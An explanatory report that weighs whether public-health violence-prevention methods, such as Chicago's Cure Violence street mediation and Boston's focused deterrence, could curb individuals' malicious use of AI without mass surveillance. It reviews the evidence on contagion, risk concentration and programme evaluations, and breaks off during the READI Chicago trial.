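# Could epidemiological violence-prevention methods curb malicious use of AI without mass surveillance?

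## What is epidemiological violence prevention, and why consider it for AI misuse?

Epidemiological violence prevention applies methods from infectious disease control to shootings and other serious violence. Its practitioners count and map attacks, work out who is most likely to commit or suffer the next one, and try to stop one attack from leading to another, mostly through persuasion and practical help. The best-known programme began in Chicago in 2000 in response to gun violence. Several American cities have combined this approach with focused deterrence, a strategy from criminology in which the authorities warn specific high-risk people or groups of the consequences of further violence and offer help to those who stop.

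Both strategies concentrate on a small number of people and leave most of the population alone. That makes them worth considering as ways to keep individuals and small groups from using AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks without inspecting everyone's conversations.

### The public-health sequence

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes the general method in four steps in *About The Public Health Approach to Violence Prevention*. Researchers first use police reports, death records, hospital charts and surveys to establish who hurts whom, where and how often. Next they look for risk factors, which make a person more likely to commit or suffer violence, and protective factors, which make it less likely. They then design and rigorously test programmes based on those factors. Finally, communities adopt the programmes that worked and keep checking that they suit local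 conditions.

A risk factor is associated with a higher probability of violence, but according to the CDC page, a person who has one may never be involved in violence. This matters more for rarer acts, because almost everyone who fits the profile of a very rare offender will be harmless.

### Slutkin's model

Gary Slutkin, a physician and epidemiologist, gave the approach its best-known form. *Blocking the Transmission of Violence* (Kotlowitz, 2008), a magazine profile of the Chicago programme, traces his ideas to his earlier work on disease. As head of San Francisco's tuberculosis programme in the 1980s, Slutkin focused on the patients with the most active infections, who were each infecting six to ten other people a year. He hired outreach workers from Southeast Asia who spoke the patients' languages and could stay with them through nine months of medication. During a cholera epidemic in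 Somali refugee camps, he and a colleague trained refugee birth attendants to find and treat the sick. Later, while working on AIDS, he came across research showing that whether people used condoms depended mainly on whether they thought their friends did.

Slutkin returned to Chicago in 1995 and opened the first site of his programme, CeaseFire, in the West Garfield Park neighbourhood in 2000. Street outreach to gangs was decades old by then, as Charles Ransford, the organisation's director of science and policy, acknowledged in *Chicago Was a Pioneer in Violence Interruption*, an article by the local public broadcaster WTTW. He said the innovation was treating shootings as an epidemic to control. CeaseFire took the name Cure Violence in 2012, and its successor organisation now trains programmes in other cities and countries. Slutkin and Ransford (2020), in *Violence Is a Contagious Disease*,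 argued that society should redefine violence as primarily a health issue. The programme does not depend on that theory, because talking an armed man out of revenge prevents a shooting whether or not violence spreads as tuberculosis does.

*Cure Violence* (Butts, Roman and colleagues, 2015) divides the model into three elements. Staff interrupt violence directly, change the thinking of the people most likely to commit it, and change the norms of the group around them.

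Violence interrupters carry out the first task. They are outreach workers who mediate disputes and talk people out of imminent violence, usually without involving the police. Programmes look for credible messengers, people whom those at risk trust because of shared experience or standing, and many interrupters are former gang members who have been to prison. Kotlowitz described one case from August 2007. Martin Torres, a former gang leader, had returned to Chicago after someone shot and killed his 17-year-old nephew. He borrowed two guns and planned to go after the killers once the funeral was over. The boy's father, Torres's brother, guessed his plan and called Zale Hoddenbach, an interrupter who had known Torres in prison. Hoddenbach spent the day of the wake with Torres because he thought every hour of delay made revenge less likely, and he kept telling him that revenge would go against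 his brother's wishes. Torres gave back the guns and left town. Months later he said he still felt ashamed of having held back.

A second group of staff does the longer-term work, each helping up to 15 people find jobs, housing or schooling. Butts and colleagues reported that to be accepted, a participant must meet at least four of seven criteria, including gang involvement, a history of violent crime, recent imprisonment and having recently been shot.

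Torres's shame shows why the model's third element is changing norms. A norm is a shared belief about what the people around you do (a descriptive norm) or what they approve of (an injunctive norm), and Torres had lived by one that required him to shoot. Staff try to weaken such norms in public. After every shooting in a programme's area, workers bring together dozens of residents to voice their objection, according to Cure Violence Global's *The Cure Violence Approach*. A potential shooter can learn from such a gathering what his neighbours approve of, but he learns less about what his friends would actually do in his place, which mattered most in the condom research.

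Nobody in this model threatens punishment. Interrupters need to know a lot about local quarrels, but they learn it from residents who choose to talk to them, and they limit what they record. In meetings they refer to "Group A" or "Individual B", and some avoid learning the names of the people whose disputes they settle. The programmes are not fully separate from the police. Butts and colleagues noted that they get information on crime patterns from the police and consult them on hiring.

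### Focused deterrence

Deterrence theory holds that people refrain from crime when they believe it will do them more harm than good. Ordinary law enforcement directs that message at everyone, while focused deterrence delivers it in person to a small group. In *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, Braga, Weisburd and Turchan (2019) identified direct warnings of increased enforcement and offers of social services as its two defining features.

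The strategy began in Boston in the mid-1990s as Operation Ceasefire. Researchers working with the police had found that the city's youth killings centred on about 1,300 chronic offenders, most of them gang members who attacked known rivals. *Reducing Gun Violence*, the researchers' own account for the Office of Justice Programs, describes the first real test. In early 1996, members of a gang called the Vamp Hill Kings were fighting one another, and three eventually died. Police cut the gang's street drug trade by close to 80 percent, while probation officers visited members' homes and prosecutors moved a gun case into federal court. On 15 May about a dozen Kings came to a courthouse, where officials told them that the crackdown was a response to their violence and would resume if the violence did. The officials also told them about Freddie Cardoza, a gang member serving more than 19 years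 after police caught him with a single bullet. The head of the city's streetworkers, who sat in the audience apart from the officials, offered help with jobs, schooling and protection from enemies.

The Kings' street stayed calm afterwards, but it had already gone quiet before the meeting. The researchers wrote that they could not tell whether the operation had ended the feud or the feud had ended on its own.

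People easily confuse the two strategies, partly because Slutkin borrowed the name CeaseFire, and some of his early ideas, from Boston. They also share the label "community violence intervention" in the R Street Institute's *Intervention over Incarceration*, a think-tank paper that describes such programmes as removing law enforcement entirely. That cannot be true of an operation that ended in federal sentences. A better argument for grouping them comes from Webster (2022), a public-health scholar who considered tightly focused deterrence, coupled with services for those at highest risk, consistent with a public-health approach.

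Focused deterrence and violence interruption make different demands on the people who carry them out. Focused deterrence requires authorities who know who belongs to a group and have some leverage over its members. Interrupters stop being useful if anyone thinks they are informants. This tension surfaced in Boston when streetworkers asked the police directly whether the head streetworker was giving them names, and the police commander replied that he did not need the head streetworker for that.

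### What the studies can show

Cure Violence reports that shootings fell by 67 percent at its first Chicago site. This figure compares the neighbourhood only with its own past, so some or all of the decline might have happened without the programme. Researchers therefore look for a comparison group.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people or places to a programme by chance. With enough people or places, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the programme. In a quasi-experiment, researchers compare treated and untreated people or places without assigning them by chance. They may pick neighbourhoods with similar histories of violence, or adjust for earlier trends, but an unmeasured difference may still explain the result.

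Most studies of neighbourhood programmes are quasi-experiments, for practical reasons. Interrupters work in a city's most violent districts, and few other districts are similar enough to compare. A review by the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority, a state agency, cites an estimate that a sound test of Cure Violence would need at least 15 to 20 neighbourhoods with the programme and as many without, more than even the largest cities can supply. In Boston, planners could not leave some gangs out for comparison because they wanted to break a cycle of retaliation that involved every gang in the city.

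The measured effect of focused deterrence can depend on study design. In 2019, Braga and colleagues found 24 evaluations, none of them randomised. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) covered 50, nine of them randomised. Crime fell by 23 percent relative to comparison groups across all 50 evaluations, and still fell by 16 percent in the nine randomised trials. Weak comparisons may have inflated the estimates for earlier programmes. The trials may also have tested a different mix of programmes, which would affect the average because those aimed at gang violence showed the largest effects.

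All of these designs depend on counting events. A study in a city with hundreds of shootings a year can detect a fall of 16 percent. No study could detect a similar fall in biological attacks, because they are so rare that a year without one is normal with or without a programme.

### Why the question arises for AI

Small-group misuse is the deliberate use of AI by one person or a small non-state group to cause serious harm. The term excludes state operations and harm that AI systems cause on their own. Large attacks have usually required skilled people, and recruiting them is slow and risks exposure. The concern is that an AI model able to find flaws in software or explain why a laboratory procedure failed could replace some of those people.

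In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that a general defence against inventions that let individuals kill vast numbers of people would require real-time surveillance of everyone. He left open whether such inventions will appear, and he also listed narrower safeguards, such as background checks for some laboratory staff.

He was describing mass surveillance, the routine inspection of a whole population's communications or conduct without suspicion of any individual. Targeted surveillance is the observation of particular people on specific grounds. The European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights makes the same distinction in *Surveillance by intelligence services*, where targeted surveillance presupposes a prior suspicion and untargeted surveillance does not. A special rapporteur's report to the United Nations (2014) pointed out that when a target exists, someone can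 weigh the intrusion against its likely value to a particular investigation. It also counted automated searches of bulk communications as mass surveillance. By that standard, software that scans every user's conversations with an AI model is mass surveillance, even if no one reads more than a handful of them.

Violence prevention offers a possible alternative to mass surveillance because neither interrupters nor Boston's police needed to monitor a whole city's communications. Each method depended on other conditions, though, and can transfer to AI only if those conditions also hold for cyber or biological misuse.

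Evaluations so far have not directly tested whether these methods would curb malicious use of AI. The nine major programmes in the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority review were judged on violent crime, gunshot injuries and emergency calls, so any claim that the methods would work against AI-enabled attacks is an inference from other kinds of harm.

The street cases show which conditions to look for. Hoddenbach could act because a relative noticed the danger and called him, Torres respected him, and several days passed between the decision to kill and the chance to do it. Someone planning an attack alone with an AI model may tell nobody. If he does reveal his intent, which researchers call "leakage", the person who hears it may not know of anyone like Hoddenbach to call.

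Boston's officials knew the Kings by name and could use warrants, probation terms and the gang's drug trade against them. Authorities have much less leverage over a hacker behind a false identity or a biologist with no criminal record. The courthouse warning also relied on gang members restraining one another, which can't happen when someone acts alone.

Norm change depends on people whose opinion the potential attacker cares about. For a young man in a gang, those people live on his street. For someone who writes malicious software, they may be on an online forum. Someone who wants to release a pathogen may have no such group.

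## Does violence spread and cluster like a disease?

Slutkin's comparison of violence with disease rests on two claims, that violence is contagious and that it is concentrated. Social contagion is the spread of a behaviour from person to person through social ties. If shootings spread this way, stopping one may prevent others. Concentration means that a small share of the population accounts for a large share of the shootings, so a small team can address much of the risk.

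Concentration and contagion can each exist without the other, and AI misuse might have one, both or neither. If the same few hundred people kept getting into unrelated fights, shootings would be concentrated but not contagious. A fashion that anyone might pick up would spread from person to person without being concentrated in a small group. Researchers have found it fairly easy to show that shootings are concentrated, but it is much harder to show that one shooting causes another.

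### The Chicago contagion study

The best-known evidence of contagion comes from Chicago. *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence* (Green, Horel and Papachristos, 2017) linked people whom the police had arrested together between 2006 and 2014. It studied the largest connected group, in which a chain of joint arrests links every member to every other. This group contained 138,163 people, about 30 percent of everyone the police had arrested in those years, and 9,773 of its members were gunshot victims.

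The researchers fitted a Hawkes process to these records. In this kind of model, which seismologists also use for aftershocks, each event temporarily raises the chance of more. Each person's risk had a background part, which varied with the season, and a contagion part, which came from associates who had recently been shot. The contagion part fades with time, as Green explained to Medical Xpress (2017), and a friend's shooting adds more to it than the shooting of a friend's friend. When the contagion part of a victim's risk was larger than the background part, the researchers attributed the shooting to contagion. They called the earlier victim who had contributed most to the risk the "infector".

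Using this method, they attributed 7,016 shootings, or 63 percent, to contagion. The average gap between an infector's shooting and the next victim's was 125 days, and the median was 83. In Chicago magazine's *How Violence Cascades Through Chicago*, Papachristos said that the people around a victim are in serious danger for three or four months after a shooting, and that outreach or trauma workers could go to them during that time.

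This study treats gunshot victims as the infectors. Police usually know who was shot but often don't know who fired, so the study tracked how the risk of being shot spread among potential victims. It observed the spread of violent behaviour only indirectly. In Thielking (2017), *Gun violence spreads like an infectious disease, new research finds*, Green said the risk spreads because someone who spends time with a gunshot victim is exposed to whatever put the victim at risk. But if two friends are in danger from the same feud, the first shooting may reveal the danger without adding to it, in which case preventing that shooting would leave the second friend just as exposed.

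### Shared danger and similar friends

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, used a question parents ask to show why contagion is hard to distinguish from other causes: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? A child named Ian might say yes because he copies Joey, because the two became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because the bridge is collapsing under both of them. Restraining Joey helps to keep Ian from jumping only if Ian copies him.

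Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. Suppose that reckless people tend to befriend each other and to get hurt, and that nobody has measured recklessness. If Joey is injured, he is more likely to be reckless, so his friend Ian is also more likely to be reckless and to get hurt later. Joey's injury therefore predicts Ian's even if Joey has no effect on Ian. Shalizi and Thomas proved that researchers who only observe a network cannot distinguish homophily from contagion unless they make strong assumptions or measure the hidden trait.

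The collapsing bridge is an example of what *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding, which arises because people who know each other also share surroundings. Two men arrested together in Chicago may live on the same block and have the same enemies. The contagion model included only one background influence, the season, so a lasting difference in danger between one circle of friends and another could look like contagion.

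The Chicago team checked whether similarity and shared circumstances could produce the pattern by themselves, and concluded that they could not. These factors may still explain part of it, and any part they explain should be subtracted from the 63 percent attributed to contagion. The study could also miss some real contagion, because its records leave out friends whom the police never arrested together.

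The model's predictive record also does not settle whether violence spreads like a disease. Green and colleagues used the model to pick out the 1 percent of the network at highest risk each day. These selections included 589 victims over the study period, compared with 475 for a model based on demographics and 728 for the two combined. However, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues pointed out in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022) that this test used the same data that had been used to develop the model, and that it relied on some joint arrests that had not yet happened when a prevention worker would have needed the prediction.

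### Gunfire in Washington

In *Is Gun Violence Contagious?*, Loeffler and Flaxman (2016) tested for contagion in Washington, DC. They used gunfire recorded by acoustic sensors from 2010 to 2012, because most illegal gunfire never reaches police records. In 2011 the sensors picked up 6,668 incidents, while the police recorded 577 firearm assaults. Like the Chicago team, they fitted a Hawkes process, but they measured closeness by distance in metres instead of by arrest links. They also let the background rate vary by place as well as time, so that a neighbourhood with constant gunfire would not look contagious just because its shootings came close together.

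Each gun violence incident triggered 0.13 more on average, typically within about 10 minutes and 126 metres, which looks like people shooting back during a single gunfight. Loeffler and Flaxman concluded that a disease model fits gun violence poorly, and that responses that take more than a few minutes will usually come too late to stop the spread.

Public holidays show how a shared cause can look like contagion. The estimate of 0.13 excluded the days around New Year and the Fourth of July, when people fire guns to celebrate. Including those days raised it to 0.43, although most of the people celebrating presumably fired because of the holiday and not because others had.

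The Washington result does not rule out the slower process reported in Chicago. If a victim's friends took revenge three months later on the other side of the city, the model would count that shooting as background. Loeffler and Flaxman acknowledged that violence spreading through social networks needs to be tested separately.

Desjardins, Roubin and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Gun Violence Surveillance with Endemic-Epidemic Modeling*, studied the same city from 2014 to mid-2025. They attributed about 79 percent of its gun violence to lasting neighbourhood conditions and about 21 percent to short local surges, with little spillover into adjoining areas. Their model related each week's incidents only to those of the week before, so it would also miss an effect delayed by 83 days. More than half of the incidents were armed robberies, and a run of those may just be one crew committing several.

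Some shootings clearly lead to others. These studies leave uncertain what share of shootings result from earlier ones, and the Chicago estimate is probably too high if read as a measure of cause and effect.

### What an averted shooting is worth

Epidemiologists use the letter R for the average number of new cases that each case causes. Suppose that R for shootings is 0.5 and that outreach workers avert 100 of them. Those 100 would have caused 50 more, the 50 would have caused 25, and so on, for a total of 200. As long as R is below 1, each averted shooting prevents this many in all, counting itself:

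1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If R is zero, the answer is 1. The workers still prevent the shooting in front of them, but they gain nothing further.

The same formula applies to the published estimates. If 63 percent of shootings result from earlier ones, each shooting causes 0.63 further shootings on average.

| R | Averted directly | Averted later in the chain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
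| 0.13 (Loeffler and Flaxman) | 100 | 15 | 115 |
| 0.5 (illustration) | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.63 (Green and colleagues) | 100 | 170 | 270 |

Most of the extra 15 in the Washington row would be part of the same gunfights, so a mediator who prevented the fight would prevent them anyway. The Chicago row is a larger claim because it implies that prevention would also reduce shootings months later and among other people.

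Even in Chicago, chains varied widely in length. The total of 270 for every 100 matches the average chain of 2.7 victims that Green and colleagues reported. Their figures imply roughly 4,100 chains, of which only 680 had more than one victim, while the longest had 469. Preventing the first shooting would therefore have prevented no others in most chains but a great many in a few, and a mediator at the scene cannot know which kind of chain he is in.

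An R below 1 also means that each chain of shootings eventually ends without intervention, so a city's shootings continue only because new ones keep occurring that no earlier shooting caused. A programme that only stopped retaliation would not prevent these new shootings, which made up 37 percent of the total in the Chicago model and 87 percent in Loeffler and Flaxman's.

### How few people carry the risk

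The evidence that violence is concentrated in small networks is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on why shootings cluster. *Tragic, but not random* (Papachristos, Wildeman and Roberto, 2015) found that 70 percent of Chicago's nonfatal gunshot victims were in co-arrest networks containing less than 6 percent of the city's population. The Council on Criminal Justice, a policy research organisation, reports that 60 percent of murders in Oakland occur within a network of about 1,000 to 2,000 people, or 0.3 percent of residents. *Identifying High-Risk Populations for a Public Health Approach to Community Violence Intervention* (Rabinowitz, Crandall and Jackson, 2026) reported that in many cities more than half of homicides involve networks of under 1 percent of the population.

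Shootings also cluster by place, but that pattern can weaken. *Spatial de-concentration of fatal and nonfatal firearm violence in Boston, MA, 2007–2021* found that the share of shootings at a street segment or intersection with at least one other shooting fell from 62 to 55 percent.

Six percent of Chicago is about 160,000 people, which can be too many to help. Outreach workers in Cure Violence programmes take on at most 15 participants each, so the city would need more than 10,000 workers. Most of their effort would go to people in no immediate danger, since only 7 percent of the people in Green and colleagues' network were gunshot victims at any point in the nine years. Oakland's network is small enough for a programme to manage, but the 60 percent figure describes murders that had already happened, and prevention workers need to know who is at risk next.

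### Predicting the next victims

Heller and colleagues tested how well police records can predict who will be shot. They trained a machine-learning model on two decades of Chicago records covering almost 644,000 people. Its inputs included each person's arrests and injuries, and those of people involved in the same incidents. They ranked 327,181 people with recent police contact by their predicted risk of being shot in the 18 months from April 2018, using only earlier information.

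The model was designed to predict shooting victims because police make an arrest in only a minority of Chicago shootings, and a model trained on arrests would partly reflect whom the police tend to arrest. Police records capture gunshot injuries far more consistently, because most victims seek medical care and Illinois requires hospitals to report these injuries. Although Black residents were heavily over-represented in the data, the model did not overstate their risk on average.

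Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 were shot within the 18 months. That is 16.6 percent, or 106 times the citywide rate. This is a very good forecast for such a rare event, but five out of six people on the list were not shot. Such mistakes matter less if a programme offers people counselling or a job than if it sends the police, and Heller and colleagues argued for using the predictions to direct social services. They estimated that a service that halved the risk for these 500 people would be worth up to $190,900 per person.

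But the same list included only 83 (2 percent) of the 4,244 people shot in Chicago during the period. Halving everyone's risk of being shot on that list would have directly spared about 41 people. Preventing those shootings could also have prevented others further along the chains, raising the total to about 110 if the Chicago estimate of R is right, or adding none if R is zero. When Heller and colleagues extended the list to 4,244 people, it captured 11.5 percent of victims, and serving everyone on it would take about 280 outreach workers.

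The model needed a long official record of arrests and injuries, but no access to anyone's conversations. A third of the eventual victims had too little recent police contact to receive a prediction. Most of the others ranked too low to make even the longer list, often because the police had recorded little about them lately. Heller and colleagues concluded that prevention programmes need other ways of finding such people. One way is for a violence interrupter to hear about a quarrel from a relative or neighbour, which doesn't depend on anyone's arrest record.

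## Do violence interrupters reduce shootings?

Interrupters who hear about a quarrel may be able to prevent a shooting, but it is hard to tell how often they succeed. Researchers have tested street mediation in about ten cities. The results range from a 45 percent fall in violence to an apparent increase.

### How interrupters handle a dispute

Suppose someone shoots and wounds a gang member, and the victim's friends start talking about revenge. An interrupter first has to hear about it. Many depend on residents they know from walking the same few streets. StreetSafe Boston, a programme that began working with 20 of the city's gangs in 2009, also got immediate alerts from the police and hospitals. According to *Streetwork at the crossroads* (Hureau, Braga and colleagues, 2023), StreetSafe's workers then found out what had happened and worked out who was most likely to retaliate or to become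 the next victim. They went to wherever people had gathered, often the scene of the shooting or the emergency room, and tried to calm them down. StreetSafe assigned a worker to each gang, so he would usually know these men already.

Workers calm disputes in several ways. *Street Outreach Conflict Mediation Strategies*, by Maguire, Telep and colleagues, lists talking someone out of an attack, bringing in a relative or a member of a church, keeping the two sides apart, and negotiating a truce. New York's workers remind a potential shooter that he could die or go to prison and that his family could suffer, according to *Do Cure Violence Programs Reduce Gun Violence?* by Avram, Koepcke and colleagues (2024). Formal truces seem uncommon. StreetSafe's workers arranged some indirect negotiations between gangs, but more often they only brought the opposing sides to the point where a pause in the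 fighting seemed possible.

Disputes can start again, so workers follow up. In Boston they watched social media for new tensions and planned trips and events around the anniversaries of gang members' deaths. Colleagues used the quiet periods to offer training, jobs and help getting identity documents.

In a study of a Brooklyn programme that Avram and colleagues cite, workers estimated that the average dispute involved 12 people and that half of the disputes would very likely have ended in gun violence. They judged that they had fully resolved 60 percent and temporarily resolved another 30 percent. Nobody can check such estimates directly, because there is no record of shootings that didn't happen.

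### Why they keep their distance from the police

The men interrupters most need to reach often distrust anyone official. READI Chicago offered jobs and therapy to men at very high risk of gun violence, 98 percent of whom had an arrest record. Grewal, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* that many had deeply distrusted everyone outside their immediate circle before they joined. Such a man has little reason to tell a stranger about a planned shooting, and even less if he thinks the police will find out.

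Programmes can still use police information if they share very little in return. Boston's police sent alerts to StreetSafe and gave its data manager access to their records of gang shootings. The New York City Comptroller's *The Cure for Crisis* (2025) recommended a similar exchange, in which the police would share live data on shootings and the interrupters' organisations would return only anonymous totals.

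Hiring people who have credibility on the street carries risks. Avram and colleagues noted that some workers have gone back to crime, and that programmes in Baltimore and Louisville have lost their funding or closed as a result. Several frontline workers in Baltimore have been homicide victims, according to the National Criminal Justice Association (NCJA).

### Chicago and Baltimore

Wesley Skogan and colleagues published the first major evaluation of the Chicago programme in 2008. They compared seven neighbourhoods that had interrupters with similar neighbourhoods that did not, using three measures of violence in each. Violence was falling across Chicago at the time. In the programme areas, 17 of the 21 measures showed a statistically significant fall. Maguire and colleagues pointed out that 19 of the 21 also fell significantly in the comparison areas, and that 11 fell further there than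 in the programme areas.

After allowing for earlier trends, the evaluators linked the programme to significant falls in 9 of the 21 measures. Hureau and colleagues reported that shootings fell by 16 to 34 percent relative to comparison areas in about half of the neighbourhoods. Gun homicides improved in only one of the seven neighbourhoods and may have worsened in two. Cure Violence Global states on its timeline that Chicago's first independent evaluation found that shootings fell by 41 to 73 percent, but those figures probably include the citywide decline.

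Baltimore's version, Safe Streets, has had at least five evaluations. *Review of Community Violence Intervention Strategies*, by McCollum, Schleimer and Rowhani-Rahbar, reports that the first, in 2013, estimated that four sites had prevented about 35 non-fatal shootings and at least five homicides. Only one site, Cherry Hill, had significant declines in both homicides and non-fatal shootings. At another, Madison-Eastend, homicides rose significantly while non-fatal shootings fell. In 2018 the same research group looked at seven sites over ten years and found no overall effect.

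In 2022 the group used a different method, called a synthetic control. It compares the programme area with a blend of other neighbourhoods, weighted so that their combined past violence closely matches that of the programme area. Later violence in the blend is an estimate of what would have happened without the programme. The group concluded that results at individual sites gave "more evidence of harm than benefit", and that the early gains had faded.

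A later Johns Hopkins University analysis of nearly 15 years of data was much more favourable. Non-fatal shootings were 23 percent lower across all sites, and homicides were 22 percent lower at the five that had been open for at least four years. Daniel Webster, who had led the 2013 and 2018 evaluations, said Safe Streets cut gun violence in a neighbourhood by about 20 percent.

The newest study, *Impacts of Safe Streets, a community violence intervention, on youth violence* (2026), covered young people aged 15 to 24 at 11 sites. Homicides in this age group were 42 percent lower than in the synthetic controls and non-fatal shootings were 21 percent lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Estimated youth homicides fell sharply at five sites and rose sharply at two. So few young people die in any one neighbourhood that chance can produce differences of this size. The researchers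 also cautioned that their results depended on modelling choices, which may partly explain why 13 years of research on Safe Streets has produced such different answers.

### New York and Trinidad

In a larger test in New York, Avram and colleagues compared 28 police precincts where programmes opened between 2012 and 2021 with 48 that had none, using records of shootings from 2006 to 2023. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the changes in the two groups to remove the influence of anything that affected the whole city equally. Shootings in the programme precincts were 14 percent lower than the comparison would predict. The reduction began in the year a programme opened, and it persisted.

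Shootings had followed similar trends in both groups before the programmes opened, which makes it less likely that the city had sent interrupters to places where shootings were about to fall anyway. The programmes also opened at different times and in all five boroughs, so a single local event could not easily explain the result.

Other explanations remain possible. The precincts with programmes averaged 43 shootings a year and the others only 8, so the two groups may have responded differently to citywide changes. Interrupters usually arrived along with legal aid, counselling and employment services, and the 14 percent figure covers all of these together. Shootings also fell in neighbouring precincts. This could be because interrupters and their clients cross precinct boundaries, or because something else was reducing violence in that part of the city.

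Using data up to 2024, the New York City Comptroller estimated a larger reduction of 21 percent, or about seven shootings per precinct each year. Both analyses came from within the city government, which funds the programmes. Avram and colleagues worked for the City Council but said that nobody else there had requested their analysis.

An earlier evaluation in Crown Heights, Brooklyn, credited the programme there with a fall of about 20 percent in gun violence. Hureau and colleagues doubted this because the four outreach workers had served 96 people in a police district of more than 96,000, spending an average of 20 hours with each over 29 months. That count excludes people who were not clients but whose disputes the interrupters mediated, so it may understate the programme's reach.

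The largest effect comes from Port of Spain, the capital of Trinidad and Tobago, where Project REASON adapted the Chicago model for 16 violent communities. After two years, the evaluators' best estimate was that violent incidents had fallen by 44.9 percent relative to the comparison area. Police reports, emergency calls and hospital admissions all fell by large amounts, so a change in police record-keeping is unlikely to explain the result.

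It is less clear that Project REASON caused the fall. Its outreach staff recruited only 64 participants in two years, and just over 40 percent of them were at high risk of involvement in gun violence. Hureau and colleagues accepted that something had reduced violence in these communities but doubted that it was the programme. Maguire and Ericka Adams, who worked on the evaluation, replied in effect that the interrupters' mediation had gone well even though the outreach had gone badly. If they are right, mediation produced nearly all of the programme's effect and was far more effective than it has been in any American city.

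### Programmes that found no benefit

StreetSafe's results are the hardest for supporters of street mediation to explain, because its staff delivered the programme as intended. They reached 469 of the 533 gang members the programme had identified as suitable, and the typical member received more than 100 hours of contact in the last three years of the study. Hureau and colleagues also measured the outcome more directly than most evaluators. They counted shootings by and against each gang, then compared the 20 StreetSafe gangs with similar gangs that had no StreetSafe worker.

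An evaluation of Boston's StreetSafe program found no benefit. Gangs in the program had between 3.7 and 5.3 more shootings each over four years than the comparison gangs, depending on the matching method, but the difference was not statistically significant. The preferred model implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 10 percent to a rise of about 64 percent, so a reduction as large as New York's would be surprising. Gang shootings across Boston fell by more than a quarter over the same period, so a comparison with only the city's past might have made StreetSafe look successful.

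Feuds between gangs could have hidden a benefit of the program. If a StreetSafe worker persuaded his gang to stop shooting at a rival gang in the comparison group, shootings would fall for both gangs, so comparing them would miss much of the improvement.

Two other programmes may have increased violence. In Pittsburgh, evaluators found no effect on homicides and a significant rise in gun assaults in areas served by One Vision One Life. Its workers spent more time with young people outside gangs than with gang members, and rarely acted to prevent retaliation after a shooting. Avram and colleagues noted that the programme had no staff working as violence interrupters, so its failure is weak evidence about whether mediation works.

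The Phoenix programme, TRUCE, reached gang members at high risk. Over 19 months, its area had 16 fewer assaults but 3.2 more shootings a month than the comparison areas, according to McCollum and colleagues. Hureau and colleagues thought the evaluation lacked a suitable comparison neighbourhood, which weakens both findings.

Older research suggests that interrupters could do harm. In Los Angeles in the early 1960s, the sociologist Malcolm Klein studied a project whose workers organised group activities for four gangs with about 800 members. Delinquency rose, and Klein concluded that the activities had made the gangs more cohesive and attracted recruits. In a second project, he dropped the group activities and had workers help individuals find jobs and schooling. Members offended about as often as before, but fewer people joined, and the gang's total crime fell. Modern interrupters who negotiate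 with gang leaders might also raise the leaders' standing, though none of these evaluations tested that.

### What the reviews conclude

Maguire and colleagues combined the evidence in a meta-analysis, which converts the results of different studies to a common scale and averages them. They screened 113,288 records, found 25 eligible studies, and could use 20 of them in their preliminary results, published in 2025. Street mediation was associated with a small but statistically significant fall in violent offences overall and a statistically significant fall in non-fatal shootings. The estimate for homicides was a slight increase, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

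They suggested that homicides may be too rare for most studies to detect a change. Chicago records about 5.6 aggravated assaults with a gun for every homicide. The team planned to publish the full review through the Campbell Collaboration, which produces systematic reviews of social policy, but it does not appear to have come out by December 2026.

Averaging many studies reduces the influence of chance but cannot remove a bias they share, such as a tendency for cities to start programmes just after violence peaks. The 20 studies also covered only ten cities, and several examined Baltimore, so they amount to fewer than 20 independent tests.

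A more favourable review, *A Systematic Review on the Effectiveness of the Cure Violence Approach* by Ransford, Williams and Slutkin, also appeared in 2025. It covered 83 findings on shootings or killings from 13 papers. Of these findings, 68.7 percent showed a fall and 32.5 percent showed a statistically significant fall. All three reviewers have close ties to the programme. Slutkin founded Cure Violence Global and led it until 2021, Williams became its chief executive in 2023, and Ransford has served as its director of science and policy.

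Their ties do not make the figures wrong, but counting findings is a weaker method than meta-analysis. It gives a small, noisy estimate as much weight as a precise one, and about half of all findings would show a fall even if the programme did nothing. The review also reported that 95.8 percent of sites outside Baltimore saw reductions, and attributed Baltimore's poorer record to local circumstances. But Baltimore is one of the most closely studied cities, and excluding a city because its results were poor makes any programme look better.

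*Adapting Cure Violence for Southwest Philadelphia* cites a count of 20 studies of the model, of which five concluded that it worked, ten reported mixed results, and five found no effect or more violence. By contrast, Maguire and colleagues noted that 13 of the 20 studies they reviewed had found the programme effective. The two sets of studies differ, and the counts may also depend heavily on how reviewers classify a programme that succeeds in one neighbourhood and fails in another.

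### The READI Chicago trial

READI Chicago was a different kind of programme, but it tested outreach workers' knowledge of who is in danger, which interrupters also rely on. It offered men 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change thoughts that lead them to act harmfully. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 2,456 men to be offered a place or to join a control group.

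A machine-learning model picked some of the men from police records, outreach workers referred others, and staff found the rest among men leaving jail or prison. Men from all three sources were in great danger. In the control group there were 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months, 52 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. Of the men offered a place, 55 percent attended at least once.

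Bhatt and colleagues chose their main outcome before seeing the results. It was an index that averaged three measures: shooting and homicide victimisations, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. The index fell by 0.049 standard deviations among men who took part, which was not a statistically detectable change (p = 0.26). If the programme had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

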